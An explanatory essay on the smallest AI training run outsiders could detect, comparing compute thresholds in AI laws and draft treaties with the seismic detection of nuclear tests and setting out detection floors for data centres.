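# The smallest AI training run that outsiders can detect

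## Training runs, computing power and the legal thresholds

An AI training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some laws already attach duties to runs above a certain size, and several draft treaties would ban the largest ones. A ban would do little good if a country could break it without anyone finding out, so it matters how big a run can get before anyone outside the organisation doing it would notice.

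Arms controllers have long worried that small underground nuclear tests could go undetected, and seismologists can tell them roughly how small an explosion their instruments can detect. A training run produces no seismic signal, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence from its electricity use, heat and chip purchases, and from people who know about it.

### What a training run consists of

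A language model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that feed into a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. The parameters start out random. During training, the computer runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this for trillions of words, in a stage developers call pretraining. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

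Since every step is ordinary arithmetic, anyone who knows the set-up can count the steps. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Two things mostly determine that total, as Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, explains in a New York Times article translated into Italian: the size of the model and the amount of data. The usual approximation is

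total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token (one multiplication, one addition), and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Published figures for training compute usually leave out some of the computing used to develop a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, records fine-tuning (later adjustment of a finished model) separately from the main figure. "Training compute" also normally excludes the experiments that led up to the final run, which can be large. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but that its development as a whole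 probably took more. So a company can keep a big facility busy for months without doing a single big run there.

AI training uses specialised processors, mostly Nvidia's GPUs or in-house designs such as Google's TPUs, and frontier work takes at least thousands of them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for GPT-6, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a short item on a Chinese games site. The chips constantly exchange results during a run, so operators normally put them close together and connect them with very fast networking.

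Electricity comes from the grid, from power plants on the site, or both. The builders of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, planned to start it on its own natural gas generators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which cooling systems have to remove. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the power that the computing equipment can draw. A run also needs staff to replace parts, which fail constantly at this scale, and to restart the calculation.

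A large training run also takes time. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that GPT-4's took 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Developers who can't or won't train for longer have to use more chips instead.

### Operations and operations per second

People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s. FLOP measures the total number of operations in a training run, while FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip, or a building full of chips, in operations per second. Bhatia gives GPT-4's total as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Spread over 95 days, that is an average speed of about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

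The same total can take far less time on faster equipment. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or one about every 31 hours if the whole site worked on them in turn. It therefore matters whether a rule limits total computation (FLOP) or speed (FLOP/s), because a modest cluster can reach a very large total if it runs long enough, and a very fast one may only answer users' questions.

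Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), the speed of one Nvidia H100. That chip went on sale in 2022 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with numbers stored in 16 bits. A single H100 at full speed would need more than 600 years to repeat GPT-4's training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip including its share of the server's power.

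The phrase "with numbers stored in 16 bits" matters because most AI chips run about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's newest design, Rubin, runs about 4.4 times as fast. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each count as one FLOP, so if a FLOP figure leaves out the number format, an estimate of how many chips the work took, or for how long, can be off by a factor of two to four.

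### The largest runs and data centres in late 2026

AI companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so nearly all the figures are outside estimates. The highest estimate for any released model is Bhatia's figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. That is more than fifty million times the total for GPT-1 in 2018. A September 2026 summary of Epoch AI's findings still lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This twofold difference is small for this field, and the most likely reason for it is that the summary did not yet include GPT-6. It seems reasonable to take 10²⁷ FLOP as the frontier, give or take a factor of two.

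According to the same summary, frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship models has grown more slowly of late. It rose a little over fortyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra in about three and a half years, or roughly threefold a year.

Some of the strongest models were also trained with much less computing power than the record run. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the company's models take to train. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and that many used far less. The statement appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's figures. According to backslashN, the 10²⁶ figure includes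 reinforcement learning. Nesov thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than that.

Data centres are easier to assess because they are visible from outside. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then estimates their power and computing capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It counts a group of neighbouring buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. The table lists the leading sites in late November 2026. Its power figures cover only the computing equipment, and the figures in the last column were calculated by simple division.

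| Site | Owner | Power (MW) | Computing speed (H100e) | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |

The rule of one kilowatt per H100e is fairly accurate, though the chips at New Carlisle need about 50% more power per unit of computing speed than those at the other three sites. Estimates of computing speed based on power can therefore be off by about that much, and the errors will grow as newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* already shows this trend. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing speed has doubled every seven.

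Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre in August 2024, a Google site in Papillion, had only 80,000 H100e. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 78,000 H100e, so it would have been close to the world record in August 2024. These comparisons include only known sites, and Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026.

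### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

Lawmakers chose training compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before a run starts, when nobody can yet test the model. How well it tracks danger is a separate question. Two of the thresholds below are law today, one in the European Union's AI Act and the other in California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI developers. The US executive order had legal force for less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

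The other four are proposals that no state has adopted. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI much smarter than people. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* are also from 2025. Their numbers here come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

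| Source of the threshold | Status | Size of training run (FLOP) | Speed of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10²⁵: extra duties | None |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10²⁶: extra duties | None |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶: reporting; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10²⁰ FLOP/s in one data centre (about 100,000 H100e): reporting |
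| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10²⁴: ban; 10²²: monitoring | 16 H100e: registration |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal | 10²⁵: ban | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | Proposal | 10²⁷: ban; 10²⁵: licence | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100e): ban; 10¹⁷ (about 100): licence |
| Aguirre | Proposal | 10²⁷: ban; 10²⁵: licence | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100e): ban; 10¹⁸ (about 1,000): licence |

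Neither law forbids a training run, whatever its size. Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts by default as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires developers above its threshold to publish information about their models' risks and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Both laws work mainly on companies that want to sell their models and so must disclose that they exist. The old US order worked in a similar way, and its main threshold was well above the computing power used to train any model that existed when President Biden signed it. The first model that Epoch AI places above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. If McCandlish's figures are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026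 still fall below California's threshold.

The treaties' limits matter most for detection, because a government that wanted to break a treaty would have every reason to keep quiet. Those limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Under Miotti's or Aguirre's 10²⁷ limit, GPT-6 Astra would have needed a licence and fallen just within the limit, at least on total FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Their rules would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which Bhatia puts at 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also have stopped the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its R1 model, at about 4 × 10²⁴.

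They give two reasons for setting the limit so low. The first is that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. The second is that training methods keep improving, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will yield a more capable model by the time any treaty takes effect than it does today. The draft separately bans further training of an existing model at a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP.

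A low limit is much harder to check than a high one. A cluster of 10,000 H100e, where Miotti's ban on hardware begins, draws about as much electricity as a small town. Scher and colleagues propose requiring registration at 16 H100e, which is two standard eight-chip servers. These fit in a single rack and draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as half a dozen electric ovens.

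## How small a nuclear test can be detected

Nuclear test bans face the same difficulty, because a small underground explosion can be hard to distinguish from daily earthquakes and mine blasts. Seismologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and they can estimate the smallest detectable explosion more precisely than anyone can yet estimate the smallest detectable AI training run.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It has not entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification is required have not ratified it, but the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, still runs a monitoring network. Its 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations add detail after the primary stations detect something. Other stations monitor sound waves in the air and the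 oceans, or sample the air for radioactive material.

### From yield to magnitude

A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, usually measured in kilotons. A kiloton is 4.2 × 10¹² joules, roughly the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. When a bomb explodes underground, much of the energy melts and crushes the surrounding rock, and some travels outward as seismic waves. Seismologists measure how strongly the ground moves at each station, correct for distance and depth, and average the results into a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion.

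The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study from the US National Academies, gives a formula for converting one into the other. It applies to a well-coupled explosion, meaning one in close contact with the surrounding rock, in places where hard rock carries the waves efficiently, such as eastern Kazakhstan or China's test site at Lop Nur:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

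A 1-kiloton test has a seismic magnitude of 4.45, and a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 6.1. Ten times the yield adds only 0.75 to the magnitude, because testers bury bigger bombs deeper, where less of the energy goes into seismic waves.

For tests below magnitude 4, the committee used a multiplier of 1.0 instead of 0.75, because nobody is likely to bury a tiny device at the shallow depth that 0.75 would imply. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons of TNT with a multiplier of 0.75 and about 20 tons with a multiplier of 1.0.

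The constant 4.45 also depends on the geology of the test site. It is 4.05 for the US site in Nevada, where young, hot rock absorbs much of the energy, so a test there moves distant seismometers about 40% as much as a test of equal yield in Kazakhstan.

### Detecting, identifying and attributing

After stations detect signals, analysts have to work out which signals from different stations came from the same event, and where it happened. Then they have to determine whether it was an explosion and, if it was a nuclear one, which country carried it out. The CTBTO detects and locates events. Under the treaty, governments are responsible for identifying and attributing them, and can add data from their own satellites, aircraft and seismometers.

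Analysts tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of seismic wave. An explosion pushes the rock outward in all directions and produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong sideways, or shear, waves. Analysts can also usually rule out an explosion if the source is deeper than about 10 km. But they can't tell from seismic waves whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. To find out for a small explosion, they generally need radioactive material or an inspection on the ground.

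The number of events to sort through grows quickly as the threshold falls. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), the predecessor of the 2012 study, reports that about 7,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4 and about 60,000 reach magnitude 3.

A seismic event can be detected but misidentified, as happened in August 1997. Seismometers picked up a disturbance of about magnitude 3.5 in the region of Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its test site, and American media soon reported that it looked like an explosion. Data from more stations placed it under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site, and later work confirmed that it was a small earthquake, as the National Research Council recounts. The instruments had worked from the start, but the early analysis located the event poorly because it relied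 on stations that all lay in much the same direction from it.

An underground test is usually easy to attribute, because its location shows which country was responsible. A test at sea would be harder to attribute, because any state with a ship could have carried it out.

A detection threshold therefore needs a probability, a region and a network attached to it. The 2012 study normally means the smallest event that three or more stations would detect 90% of the time, three being enough for a rough location. Its thresholds look like this:

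| Network | Region | Chance of detection | Magnitude | Yield (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO primary stations | Whole world | 90% | 3.8 | 220 |
| CTBTO primary stations | Asia, Europe, North Africa | 90% | 3.4 | 90 |
| CTBTO primary stations | Asia, Europe, North Africa | 10% | 3.0 | 35 |
| Regional networks | Within about 1,600 km of the stations | 90% | 2.8 | 20 |
| Regional networks | Within about 1,600 km of the stations | 10% | 2.2 | 6 |
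| Arrays in Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen | Novaya Zemlya | 90% | 2.0–2.5 | 5–15 |

The yields are for well-coupled tests in rock that carries seismic waves well. In Iran or much of Turkey, where the rock carries them poorly, the same magnitude would mean a yield about two and a half times as large.

So the detection threshold for a nuclear test can be anything from 5 tons to several hundred, depending on who is monitoring and where. It also depends on the chosen probability of detection. A 90% threshold suits a government that wants to know what it would probably catch. A government planning to cheat would want a 90% chance of escaping detection, and in Asia it would have to reduce the yield from 90 tons to about 35 to get it. It would also have to hide more than one test, because a weapons programme usually needs several. The National Research Council calculates that someone with a 90%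 chance of hiding one test has an 81% chance of hiding two and a 73% chance of hiding three.

### How the threshold fell

For most of the Cold War, the United States monitored Soviet nuclear tests from abroad, using seismic waves that travel thousands of kilometres through the deep interior of the Earth. These waves are often too weak to reveal a test of less than a kiloton. The Soviet Union carried out about 340 underground tests at its site in eastern Kazakhstan. When records from nearby stations became available after the Soviet Union broke up, seismologists found 26 that the West had missed, most of them below 1 kiloton.

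The nearby stations had recorded waves that travel through the Earth's crust. These waves are stronger at short range but harder to interpret, because the crust varies greatly from place to place. As more stations opened and analysts learned how the waves behave in each region, sensitivity improved up to tenfold in many continental areas.

The planners of the CTBTO's network aimed to detect explosions as small as about 1 kiloton. By 2002 the National Academy of Sciences expected the finished network to detect explosions as small as 30 to 60 tons in most of Europe, Asia and North Africa. The 2012 study's figure of 90 tons is a little higher, but it is based largely on operating experience with 38 of the 50 primary stations, whereas the 2002 figure was a projection.

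North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, was a real trial of the new network. US intelligence put the yield at less than a kiloton, and the National Research Council reports that monitors readily detected, located and identified the test. This fits the formula, which predicts that even half a kiloton in North Korea's old, hard rock would register at about magnitude 4.1, with more than five times the ground motion of the regional threshold. The case is good evidence of how well the instruments work, but weaker evidence of how they would do against a government trying to hide a test, because North Korea announced this one and wanted the world to believe it.

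India announced two tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998. No available station recorded either of them, although the same stations had clearly recorded a larger Indian test two days earlier. Any signal on 13 May must have been at least 500 times weaker than the earlier one. Either the explosions were tiny or they didn't happen, and the seismic record isn't enough to tell which.

### Muffled explosions

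All the thresholds so far are for tests in which the tester does nothing to weaken the signal. The best-known way to weaken it is decoupling, which means exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Most of the energy then raises the gas pressure in the cavity, so less of it reaches the rock as seismic waves.

The United States tried decoupling in 1966 with a nuclear test called Sterling, in a cavity left by an earlier and much larger explosion. The bomb had a yield of 380 tons, but its seismic waves were about as strong as those from a well-coupled explosion of 5.4 tons. Decoupling reduced the apparent yield by a factor of about 70, or about 1.8 units of magnitude.

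The National Research Council rejects a claim often made in arguments about test bans since then, that the factor of 70 means a 70-kiloton bomb could be made to look like a 1-kiloton one. It says that nobody could fully muffle a 70-kiloton explosion, and that the CTBTO's network would confidently detect the 1-kiloton signal anyway. In the only other well-documented case, the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a huge cavity in 1976 and reduced the signal by a factor of only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it, and according to news reports at the time, analysts quickly recognised it as a muffled nuclear test.

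With so few cases, a would-be cheat can't be sure how much an explosion will be muffled. Nobody has tried a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock, where the committee assumed muffling by a factor of 20 to 40. Computer models have tended to predict more muffling than tests produced. A muffled explosion can also leak radioactive gas, and satellites or spies might detect the preparations.

Experts' estimates of the largest test a state could hide have fallen accordingly. In 1988, estimates of the smallest test that a good network could reliably monitor, allowing for muffling, ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that nobody could reliably hide a test above 1 or 2 kilotons. In 2012, the National Research Council found that a state testing secretly in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton, even with full decoupling,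 to keep the chance of detection to 10%. At the best-monitored sites, the limit was a few hundred tons at most. The committee thought other ways of hiding a test were either less credible or useful only for much smaller explosions.

These figures combine measurement with judgement. According to the committee's table, a tester could in principle muffle a test of nearly 3 kilotons, and distant stations would have only a 10% chance of detecting it. The committee warned against reading the table that way, because the table leaves out the other things that could go wrong for the tester.

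### The disputed event of June 2020

A recent US accusation against China concerns an event at the very bottom of this range. In February 2026 the US government said that China had carried out a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that a station in Kazakhstan about 720 km away had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Connecticut Public (2026) reported that Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", though independent experts did not immediately agree. China denied the accusation, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

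With the multiplier for small tests, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 20 tons if the explosion was well coupled. If it was muffled by the factor of 20 to 40 that the National Research Council assumed for hard rock, the true yield would be 400 to 800 tons, which fits reports of tests in the hundreds of tons. This does not prove the accusation, because a small conventional explosion or an earthquake could also have a magnitude of 2.75.

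The CTBTO's head responded twice. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said that the network could detect nuclear tests down to about 500 tonnes of TNT. According to the think tank CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, he said in the same statement that the network had detected nothing resembling a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. CSIS also searched for seismic events at the site and found none. On 17 February, after Yeaw had given the exact time, Floyd (2026) said that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Floyd's coordinates put them nearly 60 km apart, whereas Yeaw had described a single explosion. Locations for events this small can be far off, so the distance may not mean much. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test,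 Preparations*, Floyd concluded that these data alone were not enough to determine the cause with confidence.

Floyd's 500 tonnes is much higher than the thresholds in the 2012 study, probably partly because the second statement refers to *identifying* events consistent with a nuclear test, which is harder than detecting them. The figure also has to hold for the whole world, and it is close to the 560 tons that the National Research Council calculated for regions where seismic waves travel poorly. In 2020 the network detected something well below 500 tonnes but could not identify it.

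The US has since tried to improve the evidence. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported confidential US talks with China about the suspected tests (Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). On 30 September the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The blast was meant to mimic a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to let each other visit their nuclear sites.

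### How governments chose a standard

Seismologists can estimate how likely they are to detect a test of a given size, but those estimates don't determine how much risk of cheating a government should accept. Governments have usually decided that on political grounds.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites, while the Soviets worried that inspectors would spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the talks failed to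 produce a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

The next limit was far above the smallest test that instruments could detect. In 1974 the two countries agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A test of that size registers at about magnitude 6.1. In 1976, distant stations recorded the muffled Soviet test at magnitude 4.1, which means the ground moved about a hundredth as much.

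Tests near 150 kilotons were easy to detect but hard to measure. If American analysts had applied the Nevada formula without correction, a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have looked like one of about 510 kilotons. Even corrected estimates were somewhat uncertain. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above the limit. About as many American tests also came out above it when analysts measured them the same way. A country that tests right at a limit will appear to exceed it about half the time because of measurement error. The dispute eased once the two countries cooperated closely on measuring yields at each other's test sites, and the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1990.

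In 1988 technical advisers to the US Congress argued that a total test ban could serve the national interest even if some violations escaped detection, as long as its benefits outweighed the significance of those violations. This is a more useful standard than perfect detection, which nobody can meet because there will always be some yield below which seismologists can't be sure of catching a test. Applying it means estimating what a cheat could gain from tests small enough to hide.

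The National Research Council's 2012 committee found no significant advantage for a state in tests below 1 ton, which would almost certainly go undetected. It judged that states with long experience of testing, chiefly Russia and China, could get some use out of hidden tests of up to several hundred tons, for example in modernising weapons they already had. To deploy new kinds of strategic weapon, they would need several tests of more than a kiloton, which the United States would probably detect. The committee concluded that nothing a country could learn from hidden tests would force the United States to resume its own.

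Whether to accept that conclusion depends on how much one thinks a rival's improved small weapons matter. Opponents of a test ban have tended to assume that muffling works about as well as it could, while supporters have stressed how hard it is to carry out. Daley, who describes this pattern, notes that both sides were making technical claims, but that neither side's preferred standard followed from the science alone.

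### What carries over to AI

Several of the seismologists' practices apply directly to training runs. Anyone who says that monitors could detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP should say with what probability, in which country and with which sources of information. Finding a data centre, establishing that it is training a model and working out who controls the model are separate tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A cheat will keep a run well below the size that monitors expect to detect. The 1988 standard also applies, but using it requires knowing what a hidden run could produce.

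The formula cannot be applied to training runs. An explosion releases its energy in a fraction of a second, and the strength of its signal depends on its yield. A training run's electricity use and heat depend mainly on FLOP/s, while most of the legal thresholds apply to total FLOP. At full speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and would draw about 10 megawatts, while 1,000 chips would need about four months and draw about 1 megawatt. Satellite images and power records can therefore at best establish the smallest detectable facility. Converting that to the smallest detectable training run requires an assumption about how long the run lasts.

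Lawful activity is also a bigger problem for detecting AI training than for detecting nuclear tests. Earthquakes vastly outnumber nuclear tests, but analysts can rule most of them out because they produce a different mix of waves. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may look much the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. Daley notes that the same cluster may do permitted research, commercial work and military work. To tell these apart, monitors might need data on chip use and network traffic, which could reveal commercial and military secrets, whereas a seismometer in Kazakhstan reveals almost nothing about China except how the ground moved.

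The length of a training run gives monitors one advantage. They get a single chance to record an explosion, but a run can last for weeks or months, and each week gives someone another chance to notice the building or talk about it. Monitors may also be able to act before the model is finished. However, a nuclear programme usually needs several tests, each of which adds to the risk of exposure, while a single successful training run produces a model that its owner can copy as often as it likes.

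The danger posed by a given size is also less stable for training runs than for nuclear tests. A state can learn about as much from a 100-ton nuclear test now as it could in 1996, but better training methods keep improving the model a developer can train with 10²⁴ FLOP.

Seismologists also had hundreds of explosions to calibrate their instruments against, some of known yield. An international group of scientific experts then spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind the treaty's verification system, much of it before governments were ready to negotiate a ban. Daley proposes similar joint trials for AI, in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies would measure what a monitoring system can detect, how quickly it can detect it and what secrets it leaks. Daley thinks the trials would have to run in short cycles because AI is changing too fast for a twenty-year effort.

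## What it means for a training run to be detectable

Detecting a training run can mean any of five things, each of which requires different evidence. Monitors might find the chips, the building that houses them, signs that the building is an AI data centre, signs that its chips are training a model, or the size of the run.

| What monitors want to know | Main evidence | What outsiders can learn without cooperation |
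|---|---|---|
| Who has the chips | Production, sales and customs records | A good deal about owners, less about locations |
| Where a large facility is | Satellite images, building permits, electricity records | Usually the location, if nobody is hiding it |
| Whether it is an AI data centre | Cooling equipment, company documents, staff | Often the answer, but rarely from images alone |
| Whether its chips are training a model | Readings from the chips, inspections, staff | Very little, unless an insider talks |
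| How large the run is | Records of what each chip did | An upper limit at most |

### What outside sensors show

Satellite images work best for finding and measuring buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, Khazna's in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the companies' announcements. The two did not always match, so images are useful even for publicly known sites.

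Telling an AI data centre from an ordinary one is harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought satellite images were unlikely to distinguish the two. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI. Power records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants can also draw a steady 10 MW.

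Epoch AI's directory, which covered 75 sites in August 2026, relies on permits and company documents as well as images. But its estimates of power and computing speed would be the same whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

Monitors could learn a little more at the edge of a site. Scher and colleagues compare this to inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories and could weigh and scan departing vehicles, but could not go inside. Similar monitoring of a data centre could measure its electricity, heat and network traffic. The researchers think this would give some clues about what the chips were doing, but that reasonable assurance would probably require inspectors, cameras or special hardware inside.

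Outsiders can at least use a site's power supply to put an upper limit on the size of a run. A 10 MW supply can run about 10,000 H100s, which could do no more than about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, even at full speed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a good measurement of a site's electricity use would give a reasonable approximation of its computation, though perhaps one precise enough to reveal only large violations.

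### The detection floor

A detection floor is the smallest facility or training run that a given monitoring system would find with a stated probability within a stated time. As with nuclear tests, the number means little unless the reader knows who is monitoring and how often they would detect a facility or run of that size.

The size of run that outsiders can detect probably depends most on their access. Wasil and colleagues sort ten monitoring methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use some of them alone, such as satellites and customs data. Arms controllers call these national technical means. Others require permission to inspect sites, and a few require chips with special features. The smallest run a government can detect will be much larger if it can only use satellites than if it has inspectors in the building.

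Published estimates tend to leave out some of these details. Scher and colleagues write that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably also relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The ranking is sensible, but they give no probabilities. They also partly assume help from the country's own authorities, who can demand sales records and question technicians. The usual figure for detection by satellites alone, 10 MW or about 10,000 H100e, assumes that nobody has tried to hide the facility.

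A floor also needs a false-alarm rate, because monitors could find every secret data centre by flagging every building that might hold one. A method that wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings produces 10 false alarms among 1,000 of them and 1,000 among 100,000. Small data centres resemble many more kinds of building than large ones do, so lowering the floor means investigating many more innocent sites. Under a quota like the three inspections a year that Khrushchev offered in 1963, three false alarms would use up the year's allowance.

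The timing of detection also matters. Wasil and colleagues want monitoring to give "early and reliable warning signs", where early means before the country gains any meaningful advantage from breaking the rules. Discovering a run after training has finished is often too late, because the finished model can be dangerous immediately. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control the use of the model as well as further training, which would take more invasive measures. Governments might still punish the violator or demand that it delete the model, but they would struggle to confirm that no copies remained.

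Product launches come too late to serve as a warning. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement, and a secret project might never announce anything. Construction is a better warning sign, because monitors who find a data centre while it is under construction may have months before training begins. They get no such notice of a run in an existing data centre.

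### From a facility to a training run

Four numbers determine how much computation a facility can put into a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a run achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips sometimes wait for data from memory and from each other. The table assumes 40% utilisation.

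| H100e | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Total FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 100 kW | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 2 × 10²³ |

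These times could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, rather than the five in the table. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed, and call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

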